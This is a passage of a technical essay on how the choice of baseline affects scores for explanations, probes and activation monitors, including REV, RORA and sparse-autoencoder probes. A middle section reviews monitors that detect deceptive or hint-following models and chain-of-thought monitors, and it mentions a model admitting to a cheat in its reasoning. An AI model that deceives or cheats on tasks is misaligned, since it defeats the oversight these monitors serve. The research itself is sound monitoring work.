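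The e-SNLI scores may have the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues attribute them to explanations that follow templates such as "A implies B". But a baseline such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" nearly reveals that the label is "implies", so even a good explanation could add little. Chen and colleagues tried only one way of building the baseline and left others to future work.

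A high REV score also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied REV to step-by-step reasoning from two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly and LaMDA answered 59%, and their average REV scores were 0.92 and 0.99. Each model's reasoning supported whatever answer it gave, and its scores were similar for right and wrong answers.

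### Explanations that give away the answer

When the baseline is the question, an explanation can score high just by stating the answer. Jiang and colleagues measured this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. $Y$ is the correct answer, $B$ is the question, $R$ is the explanation, and the family is T5-base, a smaller version of Chen and colleagues' model. The table compares the plain conditional score with REV and with RORA, which discounts leaked answers.

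| Explanation | Plain conditional score | RORA | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 0.145 |
| Question and answer joined | 0.505 | 0.043 | −0.005 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

Stating the answer leaves nothing to predict, so 0.673 is about the highest possible plain score. The facts that explain the answer score less than a fifth of that. REV also ranks the bare answer above the facts.

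RORA tries to measure what the explanation adds apart from the leak:

1. Train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and mark the words that contribute most to its predictions across the dataset. A small model can pick up shortcuts but is unlikely to follow the reasoning.
2. Have a language model rewrite the marked words once for each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same.
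3. Train the evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that differs between them.
4. Compare its loss on the original explanations with the loss of a model that receives only the question.

Deleting the marked words would be simpler, but the gaps can give clues. In English, for instance, a gap between an auxiliary and a main verb may suggest a missing "not".

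RORA does condition, but it uses a narrower family of predictors that must ignore the leaking words. It ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did. For individual explanations, its correlation with human scores was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. The rankings held across a wide range of settings, although a very strong penalty pushed all scores towards zero.

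The plain conditional score is right about the information, since the statement "the answer is true" does remove all uncertainty about the answer, but it doesn't measure how well a text explains the answer. RORA comes closer by treating whatever a small model can exploit as a leak. This rule is useful, but it may also discount a legitimate reason that is simple.

The same objection applies to *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025), which scores a chain of reasoning $R$ by how much it lowers uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$ beyond what the question $B$ does. The probabilities come from a language model. The method also scores each step given the question and all earlier steps, which can show where uncertainty falls. If the last step states the correct answer, uncertainty will fall there even if the earlier steps were useless.

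Leaks are harder to define when the target is a whole text. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) uses REV to score questions and answers that help a model rewrite a negative thought more positively. $Y$ is the rewritten thought, $B$ includes the original thought, $R$ is the set of questions and answers, and the family consists of trained language models. The average score was positive on all three datasets. But questions and answers that contain phrases from the rewrite would also score well.

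### Subtracting, selecting and conditioning

For probes on a language model's activations (the vectors inside the network), a natural baseline is the text the model has read. The model computes its activations from that text, so any gain must come from making information easier to use, as in the earlier example of $x$ and $x^2$.

Besides subtracting and conditioning, some studies select whichever input works better alone. With log loss and the same family of predictors throughout, the score for selecting is

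$$H_V(Y \mid B) - \min\{H_V(Y \mid B),\, H_V(Y \mid R)\},$$

which is the subtracted score with negative values replaced by zero. A joint probe can ignore either input, so conditioning never scores lower than selecting. In the earlier two-bit example, selecting misses the bit that layer 2 adds to the baseline, just as subtracting does. A null result from selecting therefore doesn't show that the second input adds nothing.

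*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used selection. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. These entries, called latents, often seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so researchers hoped they would make better inputs for probes.

The study covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. $Y$ was the task's label. The baseline was five kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B's ordinary activations, including logistic regression, boosted trees and multilayer networks. $R$ was a set of 16 or 128 latents, which the researchers probed with logistic regression. For each task, they chose the probe with the best validation score and measured it on test data.

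The score was AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. This fall was possible only because the procedure chose probes using a finite validation set, on which the worse probe sometimes scores higher. Results were no better with scarce or unbalanced data, even though the procedure then chose latent-based probes for up to 40 tasks.

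Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether the latents would help someone choosing a probe, and selection is a good way to test that. A probe on both the activations and the latents could still do better than a probe on either alone. The latents are a non-linear function of the activations, so adding them might improve a linear probe.

### Monitors with and without activations

An activation monitor is a classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to detect behaviour such as deception. The obvious baseline is another model that reads the transcript. Here $Y$ is whether the model deceived, $B$ is the transcript and $R$ is the activations. Apollo Research reports in a summary in *All Science Papers* that its best deception probes on Llama did about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that, in a competition to detect lying models,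 a text-only baseline had nearly reached the maximum score on one of two validation sets before the contest began. Probes worked fairly well within one scenario but could respond to irrelevant signals in others. Both comparisons score the detectors separately, which amounts to subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for methods in which one language model describes another's activations in words. $Y$ is the answer to a question about the input, $B$ is the input text, $R$ is the activations, and the describing model is the predictor. On some tasks, the activations seemed to provide nothing that the describing model couldn't get from the text.

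A text monitor and an activation monitor usually differ in design as well as in input, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains a difference in their scores. Oldfield, Im and colleagues kept the design the same in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). They gave models a moral question with a hint about the user's preferred answer. For runs in which the model followed the hint, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it.

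$R$ was the activations from the original run. The baseline was the same model's activations on an altered transcript, with the question paraphrased, the whole conversation put into one message, or a system prompt added. The family consisted of small trainable additions to the model's weights that became active only after the conversation ended. The researchers trained a separate monitor for each version, so the study subtracts one monitor's score from the other's. They also tested a much simpler baseline, the logit margin, which measures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer in the original run. The table gives AUROC.

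| Monitor's input | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run had the highest average for every model, both here and in a second task with prompt injections, but its lead over the best altered version was at most 0.014. The original computation therefore added little for monitors that had the exact words. The lead was often larger on the harder examples, where paraphrasing the question changed whether the model's answer depended on the hint. The logit margin did much worse on these examples, with AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the rest.

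*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used another model's activations as the baseline. $Y$ is whether a language model will answer a question correctly, $R$ is that model's hidden states for the question, $B$ is the hidden states of a different model, and the main probe family is logistic regression. The paper subtracted the AUC of the best probe on another model from the AUC of the probe on the model itself. Across all the test questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage.

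The models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual answers depend on what each model has memorised.

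This restriction handicaps the other model's probe, because any sign that the other model will succeed predicts the wrong label. This handicap cannot fully explain the result, since the same restriction produced no gap in mathematics. A conditional probe with the other model's hidden states as its baseline would avoid the problem by using all the questions.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did include a conditional comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote groups of four physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. $Y$ is whether changing the detail lowers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's log-probability for the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats. The baseline combines nine measurements that don't require activations, including the model's next-token entropy and the prompt length. $R$ is the hidden state before the model answers,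 and the probe is a logistic regression.

Adding hidden states to the nine measurements raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The evidence for this gain of 0.067 is weak, because there were only 135 groups of problems and the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The nine-measurement baseline had probably overfitted, since a classifier using only entropy, one of the nine, reached 0.727. The gain over entropy alone is only 0.045.

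*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses conditional V-information to explain why a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can beat one that reads only its output. $Y$ is the property that the monitor looks for, $B$ is the prompt, $R$ is either the reasoning or the output, and the family is the set of practical monitors. The reasoning has less Shannon information about the property than the output does, so an unlimited monitor could do no better with it. A practical monitor can do better if the reasoning makes the property easier to recognise. For example, the model might admit in its reasoning to a cheat that would take hours to find in the finished program.

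### Forecasts, images and raters

The definition also applies to numerical forecasts. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses conditional V-information to measure what text adds to a forecast based on past values. $Y$ is the future values, $B$ is the time series so far, $R$ is a vector representing the text, and the family is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. With squared error as the loss, V-information becomes the share of variance explained. The paper uses this measure rather than an estimate of conditional mutual information because ridge regression stays stable when samples are few and vectors are long. The measure is still subject to estimation error, and a strong penalty can hide a real contribution from the text.

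*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses the design of a conditional probe but doesn't call it that. For tasks that ask questions about images, $Y$ is the answer, $B$ is a vector for the question, $R$ is a vector from the vision model, and the probe family is networks with one hidden layer. The question-only probe is needed because the wording of a question may suggest an answer. For example, the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is easy to guess without an image.

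*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) measures how well different descriptions of a person help predict that person's ratings. $Y$ is the rating, $B$ is the item, $R$ is the description of the rater, and the family is a chosen set of predictive models. Conditioning on the item lets the score also reflect how well a description predicts which items the person will rate differently from others, when it would otherwise mostly reflect whether the person tends to give high or low ratings.

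### The cost of a weak baseline

In all these cases, a baseline that leaves out something easy to obtain can make the other input seem more useful than it is. Let $E$ be the omitted evidence. Including $E$ in the baseline lowers the subtracted score by $I_V(E \to Y \mid B)$, the full amount that $E$ adds to $B$. For the conditional score, the change is

$$\begin{aligned} &I_V(R \to Y \mid B) - I_V(R \to Y \mid B,E) \\ &\quad = I_V(E \to Y \mid B) - I_V(E \to Y \mid B,R). \end{aligned}$$

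The first term is what $E$ adds without $R$, and the second is what it adds with $R$. The conditional score is therefore inflated only to the extent that $R$ makes $E$ redundant. Including $E$ never lowers the conditional score by more than the subtracted score, and can raise it if $R$ and $E$ are useful only together.

The evidence a baseline omits can be trivial. One latent studied by Kantamneni and colleagues distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In the dataset, ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and human texts with a space. Including the last character in the baseline would have removed much of the latent's apparent value.

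A baseline can also be weak because the researcher uses its input badly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent-based probes using each latent's highest value across the prompt beat ordinary last-word probes on 19.6% of datasets. They then trained ordinary probes on the whole prompt too, with a method that learns how much weight to put on each word, and chose between last-word and whole-prompt probes for both types. The latent-based probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%. Apollo Research's comparison had a milder version of this problem, since its researchers put more work into refining the probes than into the GPT-4o baseline.

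The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of probe. Mishra and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.760. Its lead was 0.19 over a probe on the input embeddings, 0.11 over a classifier based on the prompt's words, and 0.03 over the entropy classifier, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.14 for the last. Only that last comparison shows whether access to activations is worthwhile when an easily computed alternative exists.

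Garg applied stricter text baselines to several well-known probing results. $Y$ was the property in the original study, $B$ was a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences, and $R$ was the model's activations. The baseline could use any of several linear and non-linear predictors. The scores for $R$ came from the published probes, so these comparisons subtract the baseline's score from the published score.

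Letter sequences in the names explained 61% of the variance in the locations of places around the world, but probes on Llama-2 did clearly better. For places within New York City, the letter sequences explained 33%, and the published probes explained 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest. The New York City result could come entirely from borough names and numbers in the text.

Probes for whether a statement is true did better against a text baseline. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reached 97% accuracy. But for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, a text classifier reached 92–98% accuracy and the probes 94–98%. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal those attributes, so the probes had almost no room to improve on the text classifier. Garg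 rightly concludes that we can't tell from these scores whether the model has an internal representation of the user. To show how much a result depends on the baseline, Garg recommends reporting results for a series of baselines, each containing everything in the one before.

Even a good baseline doesn't make scores comparable across datasets, because the input may contain more information about $Y$ beyond the baseline in one dataset than in another. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. $Y$ was the logarithm of the total weight that the studies should receive, $B$ was their reported sampling variances, $R$ was the Transformer's hidden states, and the probes were linear. The weights depend on the sampling variances and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the model has to infer from the reported results.

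When Garg moved to data with more sampling noise, the conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the most that a linear predictor could gain from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the lower conditional gain is not evidence that the representation became worse.
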